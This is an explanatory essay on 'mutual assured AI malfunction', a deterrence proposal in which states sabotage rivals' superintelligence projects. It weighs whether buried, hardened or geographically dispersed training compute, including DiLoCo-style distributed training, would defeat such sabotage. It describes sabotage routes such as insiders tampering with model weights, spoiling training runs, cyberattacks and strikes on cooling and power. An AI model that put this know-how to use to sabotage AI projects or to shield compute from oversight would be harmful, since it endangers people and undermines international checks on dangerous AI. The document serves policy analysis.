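# Hardened and dispersed computing as a challenge to mutual assured AI malfunction

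## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and why does it need AI projects to stay vulnerable?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which states are deterred from seeking dominance through artificial intelligence because they expect rivals to disable any attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the idea in March 2025, in their policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and building up a state's economic and military strength, but MAIM is its central idea and has drawn most of the debate.

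Mutual assured AI malfunction was proposed as an alternative to a plan in which the United States would run a "Manhattan Project" for AI, pull far ahead and then dictate terms to everyone else. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave two reasons for doubting that plan. He said China had closed much of the gap, so nobody could count on a large lead. He also said the project could not be kept secret, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

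### Why a rival would act

The Center for AI Safety summarized the case for expecting sabotage as a dilemma in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Rivals have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not the state keeps control of it. If the state keeps control, it can undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the state itself.

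*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone could respond, so the fear of domination does not depend on any one weapon. Some of those inventions, such as a working missile defense or sensors that locate hidden submarines, might cancel nuclear deterrence. Promises would not help much, because a rival such as Russia, the paper's example, would not rest its survival on an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use. The fear that a state will lose control of its AI gives even its allies a reason to object.

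Both fears center on what the proponents call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. That would amount to ten million researcher-years of work in a year, though the real gain would be smaller because experiments also need chips and time. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore not reassured that the United States and China are only months apart, since that gap could become unbridgeable if the leader started a recursion and the follower did not.

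Whether rivals can stop a recursion depends partly on how long it takes. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have recursion leading to superintelligence in months to years, which leaves rivals time to notice and interfere. Critics think it could take days or weeks. If they are right, rivals might act too late even against an unprotected data center.

### The escalation ladder

The proponents call any act that disables or degrades a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They arrange these attacks on an escalation ladder, which ranks hostile acts from least to most severe.

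The least aggressive step is espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages, breaking into employees' phones, or watching its facilities. Espionage damages nothing, but a state can use it to learn what its rival is doing and where a later attack would be effective. Hendrycks thinks this is currently easy. In his view, one undisclosed flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most of the leading American developers.

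Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders, some of them under extortion, could tamper with training data, chipmaking equipment, or a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training). Hackers could make chips fail more often, or quietly spoil a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. Training is erratic even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program, as a precedent.

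The third rung is overt cyberattacks, which delete code or target the chips' cooling or a nearby power plant. The victim knows that it has been attacked. Kinetic attacks are higher on the ladder. They use physical force, such as missiles, bombs or drones, against the data center or the power plant that supplies it. Hendrycks called this step "pretty needless" in the interview, since a state could disable the power supply by other means. He would still like data centers to be far from cities, so that disabling a power plant does not cut off electricity to homes.

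The top rung is broader hostilities, meaning large attacks on many data centers at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI. A similar ladder in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also puts the destruction of AI chip supply chains at the extreme end.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, notes that a ladder of attacks ordered by severity gives the target a chance to back down between steps. The ladder also lets an attacker who is unsure whether mild measures will work try them first, and show resolve as it escalates. MAIM's proponents clearly hope that the lower rungs will be enough.

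### Credibility, denial and punishment

Deterring someone means making an act less attractive by threatening a bad consequence. A threat deters only if it is credible, meaning that the target believes the threatener both can and will carry it out. For example, a parent who threatens to cancel a holiday two hours into the drive could turn the car around, but his children may reasonably doubt that he will.

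Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial dissuades an actor by making the act likely to fail. MIRI gives the example of arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens a loss that outweighs the gain even if the act succeeds, and MIRI's example is economic sanctions against the invader.

MAIM deters mainly by denial. Its proponents write that states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". A state gives up the attempt because it expects to spend money on a project that will be sabotaged. MIRI points out that only the top of the escalation ladder, where the threats extend beyond AI, relies on punishment.

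A little arithmetic makes the dependence on vulnerability plain. Let G be what a state thinks success is worth, C what the project costs, p the chance that rivals disable it, and L the further loss that rivals would inflict as punishment. A state that simply weighs expected gains against costs will hold back when

(1 − p) × G < C + L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 times the project's cost. Without punishment (L = 0), rivals need a better than 99 percent chance of disabling the project to deter it. If protection cuts their chance to 50 percent, denial alone is not enough, and they must also threaten a punishment worth more than 49 times the project's cost. Protection therefore makes deterrence rely less on denial and more on punishment.

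Real governments do not calculate like this. MIRI thinks leaders who dislike risk might give up at much lower odds of sabotage, rather than lose a huge investment and perhaps start a fight, but leaders who believe the alternative is subjugation by a rival may continue even when sabotage is very likely. MIRI also doubts that mere delay would deter anyone seeking world dominance.

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues pointed out a further weakness of pure denial. A state that stops its project under threat loses about as much as it would have lost in the attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that continues, because that state must spend on protection what it would have spent on research, and its choice to protect a dangerous project reveals its intentions. This seems a fair reply, but it describes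 slowing a rival down, and the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" implies more than that.

Thomas Schelling, the economist and theorist of nuclear strategy, also counted reassurance among the requirements of deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that the target must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. Under MAIM, a state that runs ordinary AI services and stays away from recursion has to trust its rivals to recognize this and leave its data centers alone.

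### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. MAD depends on each side's cities being vulnerable and on enough of its weapons surviving a first attack to retaliate, a capability called a secure second strike.

MAIM requires AI projects themselves to stay vulnerable to attack. Hardening a data center therefore weakens MAIM by making it less certain that an attack would disable the project, whereas hardening a missile silo strengthens MAD by making retaliation more certain. A hardened data center is more like missile defense, which threatened to remove the vulnerability on which MAD relied. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw this parallel, noting that the superpowers restricted missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and suggesting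 similar understandings against fortifying AI projects.

Several critics have argued that MAIM falls short of MAD. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questioned whether retaliation would be reliable and whether a victim could tell who had sabotaged it. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAD is the wrong standard because MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. Rivals disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development. MAIM therefore needs no second strike. It does not need attribution either, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if no one can identify the saboteur. They add that MAD itself has held up even though reality has not always fit its textbook assumptions of rational leaders,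 secure second strikes and overwhelming arsenals.

This answers the objection that MAIM has no second-strike force, but it also makes it more important that AI projects stay vulnerable. A state can still carry out a threat of retaliation after failing to prevent the act it feared. But if it threatens preemption and then finds that it cannot reach the target, it can only threaten punishment.

### A description and a recommendation

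The term "mutual assured AI malfunction" covers two claims. The descriptive claim is that states already have the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI projects, and will sabotage any bid for dominance whether or not anyone signs a treaty. The normative claim is that states should preserve this situation and make it safer. They should spell out the escalation ladder, prepare cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles, permit inspections, and refrain from putting their projects beyond the reach of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the arrangement as a stopgap for some years, until states can build a deterrence regime that they can verify.

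*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the default regime more confidently than the evidence supports. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says only that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default" if sabotage is easy enough, and that its stability would require each side to have sufficient visibility and sabotage capability. Hendrycks himself told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and was not claiming that China's government already thought in these terms. MIRI asks why, export controls aside, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps no project has looked close enough to superintelligence to provoke them, but in that case calling MAIM the default regime is a forecast.

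Hendrycks and Khoja say that AI development is "currently vulnerable". Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most developers is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that fixed all this soon would lose much of its competitive position. But these obstacles to protection could weaken with time or money. If they do, AI development will no longer be vulnerable in this way, and recommending that it stay vulnerable will mean asking states to forgo protection they could have.

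### Three ways to protect a project

Hardening means making a site harder to damage, by burial, reinforcement, air defense, backup systems or cybersecurity. Dispersal means spreading computing over many separate sites, so that losing a few does not stop the work. Concealment means hiding where computing is or what it is used for. A state can combine them. An attacker needs a stronger attack to damage a hardened site and more attacks to stop a dispersed project. If a project is concealed, the attacker has no target and perhaps no warning that it is time to act. Arnold (2025) focuses on this last problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. He argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, and he thinks this is harder than its proponents acknowledge.

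Even partial protection can undermine mutual assured AI malfunction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a world in which AI projects have become very resistant to hackers and saboteurs but not to missiles. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of ballistic missile attack, with no milder options left, and the paper judges that situation dangerously unstable.

The challenge to MAIM is that a state may be able to bury, spread out or hide its frontier compute (the chips, power and cooling used to train and run the most capable AI systems) well enough to keep it running through an attack. Its rivals would then have to drop their threat, which would no longer be credible, or back it with a military campaign far larger than the limited sabotage MAIM's proponents have in mind.

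## Can a frontier data center be buried deep enough to survive?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that a state trying to protect a bid for superintelligence might bury its data centers, since nobody can currently defend a surface site from hypersonic missiles. They think this would work badly. They estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years. The extra cost leaves less money for chips and pushes total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling existing, smaller installations. Enlarging the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be "prohibitively difficult".

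They cite no source for these claims and don't give the size or depth of the site they have in mind. Hendrycks and Khoja left the figures out when they repeated the argument in September 2025. The case that burying a frontier data center is impractical therefore depends on other people's findings on costs, heat and bombs.

### What would burial cost?

Few people have published cost estimates for a buried data center. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports some from Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker firm Survival Condo. Hall thinks a new nuclear-hardened bunker for a data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, before energy, cooling and servers. That is about twice the cost of building above ground. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface.

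If a surface data center takes 1.5 to 3 years to build, the multiple in *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that a buried one would take 4.5 to 15 years. Hall's estimate of "more than three years" is much lower, but it has no upper limit, and most of his clients want something smaller than a city block. Neither estimate comes from anyone who has built a frontier data center underground.

Hall's price of $2,000 per square foot allows a rough estimate of what an underground shell would cost. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes an American company's plan for an underground data center with up to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment on 30 acres, or about 1.3 million square feet. At Hall's price, the shell would cost $2.6 billion. That is less than a tenth of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE, a 1,000 MW cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi,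 as reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But Renaissance hopes to sign its first deals only in 2027, so nobody has shown that its planned density is achievable. If the same equipment needed ten times the floor space, the shell would cost $26 billion, nearly as much as all of Stargate UAE.

A buried frontier data center may well cost several hundred billion dollars, but the digging need not be the main reason. At Stargate UAE's price, a 10-gigawatt (GW) project would cost $300 billion even on the surface.

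The delay probably matters more than the money. A state could keep training on surface sites while it dug, but those sites would stay exposed, and rivals would have years to sabotage the construction. The point about expansion holds for a single site, because ten times as many chips of the same kind would give off ten times the heat, and the shafts and pipes would be too small to remove it. The point is weaker if the state swaps in newer chips that do more work for the same power, or digs a second site.

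### Digging, heat and power

A single hall covering the 30 acres and ten meters high would have a volume of 1.2 million cubic meters, and digging it would mean removing about 3 million tonnes of rock. Large open-pit mines move that much in weeks. Cutting caverns is slower, and engineers have to leave pillars of rock to hold up the roof, so a real site would spread over a larger area. Still, underground hydroelectric stations of more than a gigawatt already have huge caverns with high-voltage cables running out of them.

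The amount of digging depends heavily on the terrain. Builders who tunnel into the side of a mountain can leave the rock overhead in place. On flat ground, builders who dug an open pit to put 60 meters of cover over the same hall would have to remove about 8.5 million cubic meters and then put most of it back.

Heat is a harder problem than rock. A hydroelectric station sends its energy away through cables, whereas a data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, which must then get out. The usual way to remove it is to evaporate water in cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water at typical cooling-tower temperatures absorbs about 2.4 million joules. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, so removing 1 GW of heat takes

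1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ 417 kilograms of water a second,

or about 0.4 tonnes. Over a day that comes to 36,000 tonnes.

The vapor also has to escape. Each kilogram of air passing through a cooling tower carries off roughly 80,000 joules, depending on the weather, so removing 1 GW of heat takes about 12.5 tonnes of air a second, or roughly 11,000 cubic meters. If the air moves at 10 meters a second, the openings must total more than 1,000 square meters, the area of a square over 30 meters on each side. Builders could use many smaller shafts instead, but these would need the same total area.

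A site next to the sea or a large river could pump water through for cooling and return it warmer. Removing 1 GW of heat takes about 24 tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. Underwater intakes would be harder for an attacker to locate and hit than cooling towers.

The power supply raises similar problems. HeadTopics' *AI Data Center ใต้ดินไทย* reported the calculations of a lecturer at King Mongkut's Institute of Technology Ladkrabang, in Bangkok, for a site of the size Renaissance proposes. He assumed that cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the power the computers use, which brings the total to 1,200 MW. (The water needed for evaporation rises to half a tonne a second.) Renaissance intends its design to work without the grid, but the lecturer pointed out that the site would still need a supply of energy. An efficient gas plant would burn between 1.44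 and 1.57 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year, or about 4,000 tonnes a day. Running the site on stored electricity for 24 hours would take 28.8 gigawatt-hours.

If the generators are underground too, they need air and exhaust shafts, and at the efficiency he assumed they give off another 0.8 to 1 GW of heat. A buried nuclear reactor would need no air for combustion and no daily fuel deliveries. But reactors typically produce about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, so the site would have to get rid of about three times as much heat as the data center alone produces.

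### How far this is from what exists

Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves, as The Straits Times noted. These sites show that computers can run underground, but not that anyone can cool a gigawatt of them there. The cheapest facility Hall's firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, at $45 million. Even if someone could equip it as densely as Renaissance proposes, it would hold only about 41 MW, or 4 percent of Stargate UAE's capacity.

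Military plans are small too. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* described two companies that want to bury modular AI computing for the American armed forces, using a truck-mounted drilling rig. Armada makes the modules, the largest of which is 10 MW. Matching Stargate UAE would take 100 of them, and matching the 5-GW campus that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) originally planned around it would take 500. Small buried sites may be enough for military command or for running a finished model, but they are much smaller than a frontier training site.

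### What has to stay near the surface

A buried gigawatt site would therefore still have many parts above ground or just below it. Grid power arrives at a substation. Cooling towers need open air, and generators need air intakes and exhausts. Fuel, staff and spare parts come in through tunnel entrances, and fiber-optic cables need entry points.

A buried data center's transformers can stand in caverns, as they do at some hydroelectric stations, and its fiber can enter by several deep routes. Even if the fiber is cut, a training run can continue if its data and chips are all on one site. An intelligence recursion could in principle do the same, but a data center that serves outside customers could not. Cooling is the hardest to protect because the heat must eventually reach air or open water.

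### How deep can a bomb reach?

The largest conventional bunker-busting bomb is the American GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes). The US military wanted a more powerful weapon against well-protected sites that would not break the taboo on nuclear weapons, according to Scientific American. Satellite and inertial guidance steer the bomb to its target, its steel-alloy case drives it through the ground, and then a warhead of roughly 5,000 pounds explodes, according to the think tank FDD (2025).

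Published estimates of how deep the GBU-57 can penetrate vary. Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon* (2025) gives 200 feet (61 meters) of reinforced concrete or 130 feet (40 meters) of rock. FDD gives at least 200 feet, without specifying the material, and adds that newer versions may go deeper. The true figure is classified, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), so these estimates are best read as rough guides.

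An attacker can reach deeper by dropping several bombs, but an expert told NPR that the second must fall into essentially the same hole as the first. The attacker also must know where the halls are. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, described a new fuze meant to make the bomb more likely to succeed when intelligence about the target is uncertain. The Air Force had postponed it to fiscal year 2025 at the earliest.

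Only the United States can deliver the GBU-57. The B-2, which carries two, is its only aircraft equipped to drop the bomb in combat. The United States had 20 bombs in 2015, and after the June 2025 attacks on Fordow and other Iranian sites, Forecast International thought fewer than six were left. The Air Force is planning a successor, the GBU-76/B, according to TWZ's *Next Generation Penetrator Bomb Slated To Replace MOP Has Been Designated GBU-76*.

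If a data center lay under 200 meters of rock and each bomb deepened the hole by a full 40 meters, an attacker would have to hit the same spot five times to reach one hall, and a large site would have many halls. A state with suitable mountains can therefore probably bury its chips too deep for any conventional bomb now in service. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but its officials are considering the mountains in the north and northeast for the facilities that hold the most sensitive data.

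Burial also affects rivals unequally. The United States could threaten a shallow underground site in China with the GBU-57 if its bombers could get through Chinese air defenses. China does not have that bomb, so it would need another weapon to reach an American site at the same depth, or have to attack the equipment on the surface.

### Functional defeat

Attacking a buried data center's power and cooling equipment may be enough to stop it from working without destroying its core, which military planners call functional defeat. Chips that lose their cooling have to shut down within minutes, however much rock is above them. Mint's *Decoded* made the same point about surface data centers, where damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a site even if its servers are intact, and repairs are slow when parts are expensive or hard to obtain.

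The Iranian drone attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in March 2026 did some of their damage in this way. According to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the drones hit two data centers in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September, AWS concluded that it could not restore access to what it had hosted at two of the sites and nowhere else.

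Burial can still mean that an attack interrupts a project instead of ending it, because it protects the chips, the part of a data center that some states find hardest to replace. The three Yandex data centers that Ukrainian drones struck in October 2026 housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Martin thinks Russia will struggle to replace. If the chips had been deep underground and the drones had wrecked only cooling towers, Yandex would have needed pumps, fans and transformers instead of new chips.

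How long the interruption lasts depends on repairs and reserves. Suppose repairs take r days, buried reserves last b days, and the attacker strikes again every s days. If repairs take longer than the reserves last, and are complete before the next strike, the site works for a fraction of the time equal to

1 − (r − b) ÷ s.

As a hypothetical example, if repairs take 30 days and strikes come every 40 days, a site with no reserves works a quarter of the time. With two weeks of reserves, it works 60 percent of the time, provided the operators can refill them between strikes. Keeping spare pumps and transformers in the tunnels shortens repairs, and each day saved helps as much as an extra day of reserves.

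Two weeks of reserves would be enormous, however. A site with 1,000 MW of computing, using half a tonne of water a second, would need about 600,000 tonnes, enough to fill half the hall imagined earlier. A gas plant would also need 55,000 to 60,000 tonnes of fuel, plus water for its own cooling. Operators could make these supplies last longer by running only some of the chips.

Stored water also works well only while the vapor can escape. If the attacker blocked every vent, the water could absorb heat only by warming up. Warming it by 30 degrees absorbs far less energy than evaporating it, so the two-week supply would last about 18 hours. The builders would need many widely spaced vents and equipment to clear them.

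On-site generation helps against an attack on power lines, but the generators have their own vents, which can also be attacked. Reserves could carry a buried site through a single raid or a short campaign, but an attacker able and willing to keep striking could probably hold it well below full power. That would delay the site's work, though MIRI doubts that delay alone would deter a state seeking world dominance.

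### Cheaper protection

Jones found that few data-center companies are going underground and that many prefer fences, cameras, vehicle barriers, forced-entry-resistant doors and blast-proof windows. A security consultant told her that the industry had worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives, while missiles had "not been the top priority".

Data-center owners can partly protect their sites against drones at modest cost. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* reports advice from Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability. Operators can build screens around generators and ventilation units, and hang nets to obstruct aerial surveillance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of an approaching drone. But aviation law generally forbids private companies to jam or shoot down drones without official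 permission, and some newer drones emit no control signal to detect or jam.

A government does not face the same legal limits, and the UAE gives the clearest view of what one might do. Iran threatened Stargate UAE in an April 2026 video that showed a map of the site. Officials are now considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection from air attack, and the rest of the campus would probably be split among several sites, some of them underground. A rich government that has seen missiles land nearby therefore seems to be choosing a mix of measures and burying only part of the campus. Reuters could not establish the cost or how close the plan was to being final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that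 work was going ahead as planned.

Spacing the buildings apart is another fairly cheap measure. If a warhead destroys one hall, the next can keep running, as long as the two do not share a substation or cooling plant. Spacing requires more land, longer cables and duplicate equipment. Thick concrete protects against fragments, small drones and near misses, but a large missile that hits the roof directly may still get through.

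Goldman reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region by August 2026. Philip Wray, an insurance executive, told him that data centers are in effect giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and that little can harden them against bombs and drones. Goldman wrote that the usual answer is redundancy, which lets customers get their data and computing from another site. This works for a cloud service with spare capacity elsewhere, but it helps a frontier project less. The project can keep copies of its model in many places, but few other sites would have enough chips to continue training it.

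Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, is less pessimistic. He argues that AI infrastructure is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. He has a point about small attacks, because governments could place data centers under the same air defenses. RAND's *Passive Defenses in Major War* (2025) partly supports his view. It found that passive defenses, which protect a target without shooting anything down, can reduce the effects of precision weapons and help persuade an enemy that an attack is too risky. That finding concerns military forces, though, which can often move, whereas a data center is very large and immobile.

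### Which attackers would each level stop?

The table gives a rough judgment for a gigawatt site. It covers only physical attack, because hackers and insiders can bypass all of these measures.

| Protection | Would probably stop | Would probably not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards, screens and nets | Intruders, car bombs, some small drones | Larger drones, missiles |
| Reinforced halls, spacing, separate power and cooling | Total loss from one or two hits | Many accurate missiles |
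| Jamming, interceptors and missile defense | Small raids by a weaker state or armed group | Large salvos, hypersonic missiles |
| Shallow burial | Destruction of the chips by drones and most missiles | The GBU-57; attacks on power and cooling |
| Burial under hundreds of meters of rock | Destruction of the chips by any conventional bomb now in service | Attacks on power and cooling |
| The same, with weeks of reserves and spare parts | A single raid or short campaign against power and cooling | Repeated strikes by a major power |

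The cheaper measures matter most to a country like the UAE, whose likely attackers have drones and a limited number of missiles. If the United States or China attacked the other, these measures would mainly increase the number of weapons needed. Deep burial would do more because it could save the chips, but either country could still shut down a buried gigawatt site temporarily if its missiles reached the cooling plant. It would have to keep attacking to prevent the site from reopening.

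## Can frontier AI development be spread over many distant sites?

An attacker may still stop work at a buried data center by hitting its cooling system, however deep the data center is. A state can avoid depending on any one cooling system, without digging, by spreading its frontier compute over many smaller sites. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, thinks large training runs don't need one large block of computing. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the opposite view, which is the usual objection to dispersal, as conventional wisdom.

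### Why training has favored one site

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out which changes would make the model predict that text better, and apply them. To go faster, developers keep several copies of the model on separate groups of chips and give each copy part of the batch, a method called data parallelism. After every step, the groups must pool their proposed changes, or gradients, so that the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that this requires chips to update each other several times a second.

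Inside a data center, short and very fast cables carry the traffic. Over long distances the exchange can take longer than the computing. Suppose two sites are training a model with one trillion parameters and use two bytes for each. At every step each site must send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. That takes

16,000 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

on a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and 1.6 seconds on a link of 10 terabits per second. If the computing for each step takes five seconds, the slower link leaves the chips idle 97 percent of the time. The faster one leaves them idle 24 percent of the time.

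The public internet is slower still. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts its bandwidth at roughly 1/100 to 1/1,000 that of a data center's internal network. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that computers uploading at 60 megabits per second, a typical home speed, would need 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary data parallelism.

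Distance itself is a minor problem because a signal in optical fiber covers 4,800 km in about 24 milliseconds. A developer with distant sites still has to buy higher-bandwidth links or find a way to send less data.

### How to send less

In 2023 Google researchers published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which makes exchanges rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own data. It then reports how far its weights have moved. With M sites, the average movement is

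Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start stands for the weights that all the sites started from and θ_m for the weights that site m has reached. The method uses Δ to update the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier updates, and every site starts again from the result. The momentum matters, because simply averaging the copies gives a noticeably worse model.

The first tests were small, with models of 60 to 400 million parameters running on at most eight chips, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). But sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the trillion-parameter example, sites would compute for 2,500 seconds and then exchange data over the slower link for 160 seconds, so the chips would be idle 6 percent of the time.

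Compression shortens each exchange. Developers can store each number in fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to four would cut the 160 seconds to 40. They can also send only the largest changes, while each site saves the changes it left out and adds them to later messages.

A third saving in bandwidth comes from sending data while the chips keep working. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time in the background. Epoch AI says that this method, combined with four-bit numbers, reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

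These methods still required all sites to keep pace with one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their sites, called learners, train independently, and a central program collects fragments from whichever learners are ready. The program merges the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. It can proceed with only one learner reporting. A learner that drops out can rejoin by copying the current state from another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) instead relaxes synchronization by letting the copies of the model differ slightly after each exchange, and reports that training also copes better with communication failures.

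### What it costs in quality

DiLoCo loses some quality as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites results from 2025 in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, a network of M sites would need

1.5^(log₈ M)

times as much computing as a single site to produce an equally good model. That is about 1.8 times for 23 sites, 3.8 times for 1,000 and 6 times for 10,000. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it at anything like the larger numbers.

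The newer results are better. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with five billion parameters on a trillion tokens (fragments of words), using eight learners. It averaged 69.8 percent on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for a conventionally trained model. Models of up to nine billion parameters gave similar results. These results don't quite rule out a penalty from distributed training, because the conventional models' averages varied by up to a point between runs. After further training for practical use, the distributed model did better than the conventional one in mathematics and worse on a test of knowledge.

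### Surviving the loss of a site

Whether training can continue after a site is lost matters a great deal for MAIM. In a conventional run, one failed machine can halt all the others. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed roughly every half minute. Conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for training split among eight independent learners.

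Random chip failures are much milder than missile strikes because the chips soon come back online, but *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) also reports that training continued after whole learners were lost. If the computing were split equally among eight sites, destroying one would remove an eighth of it and leave the rest running.

The project might also be able to add replacements without stopping training. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues started with four learners and at times raised the number to 16, which cut training time by 38 percent. The learners can use chips of different generations, so a state could use older hardware. The central program is an obvious target, but it runs on ordinary processors rather than scarce AI chips, so keeping spare copies in other places should be cheap.

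### Linked campuses of one company

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. Companies have trained at a much larger scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several data-center buildings. Epoch AI suspects that it used two to four buildings close together, and estimates that training took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Later frontier models may have used more buildings, but developers publish little about where they train.

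Spreading computing across neighboring buildings offers little protection against a serious attack, particularly if the buildings share a substation. Training over longer distances has mostly been limited to tests. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training* reports no meaningful loss of performance. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have been, and the sites could have used existing connections.

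Microsoft is planning a network of large AI data centers for training across several regions. Linked campuses are therefore becoming part of ordinary company planning, even when companies aren't trying to make them survive an attack.

### A national network of large sites

The most detailed public design for a frontier training run across a whole region is a hypothetical one that Epoch AI published in 2025. It places data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and connects them with a 4,800-km ring of fiber. Together the sites would draw 10 GW, hold about 3.7 million chips and complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in roughly 100 days. That is about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run at the time.

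The sites synchronize after every step, as they would in one building, instead of using DiLoCo, so spreading them out should not make the model worse. Epoch AI assumed a model of 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which means about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. With links of 6,000 terabits per second between neighboring sites, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, training would take less than 5 percent longer.

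Those links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but would still be a minor expense. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion to construct the data centers and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

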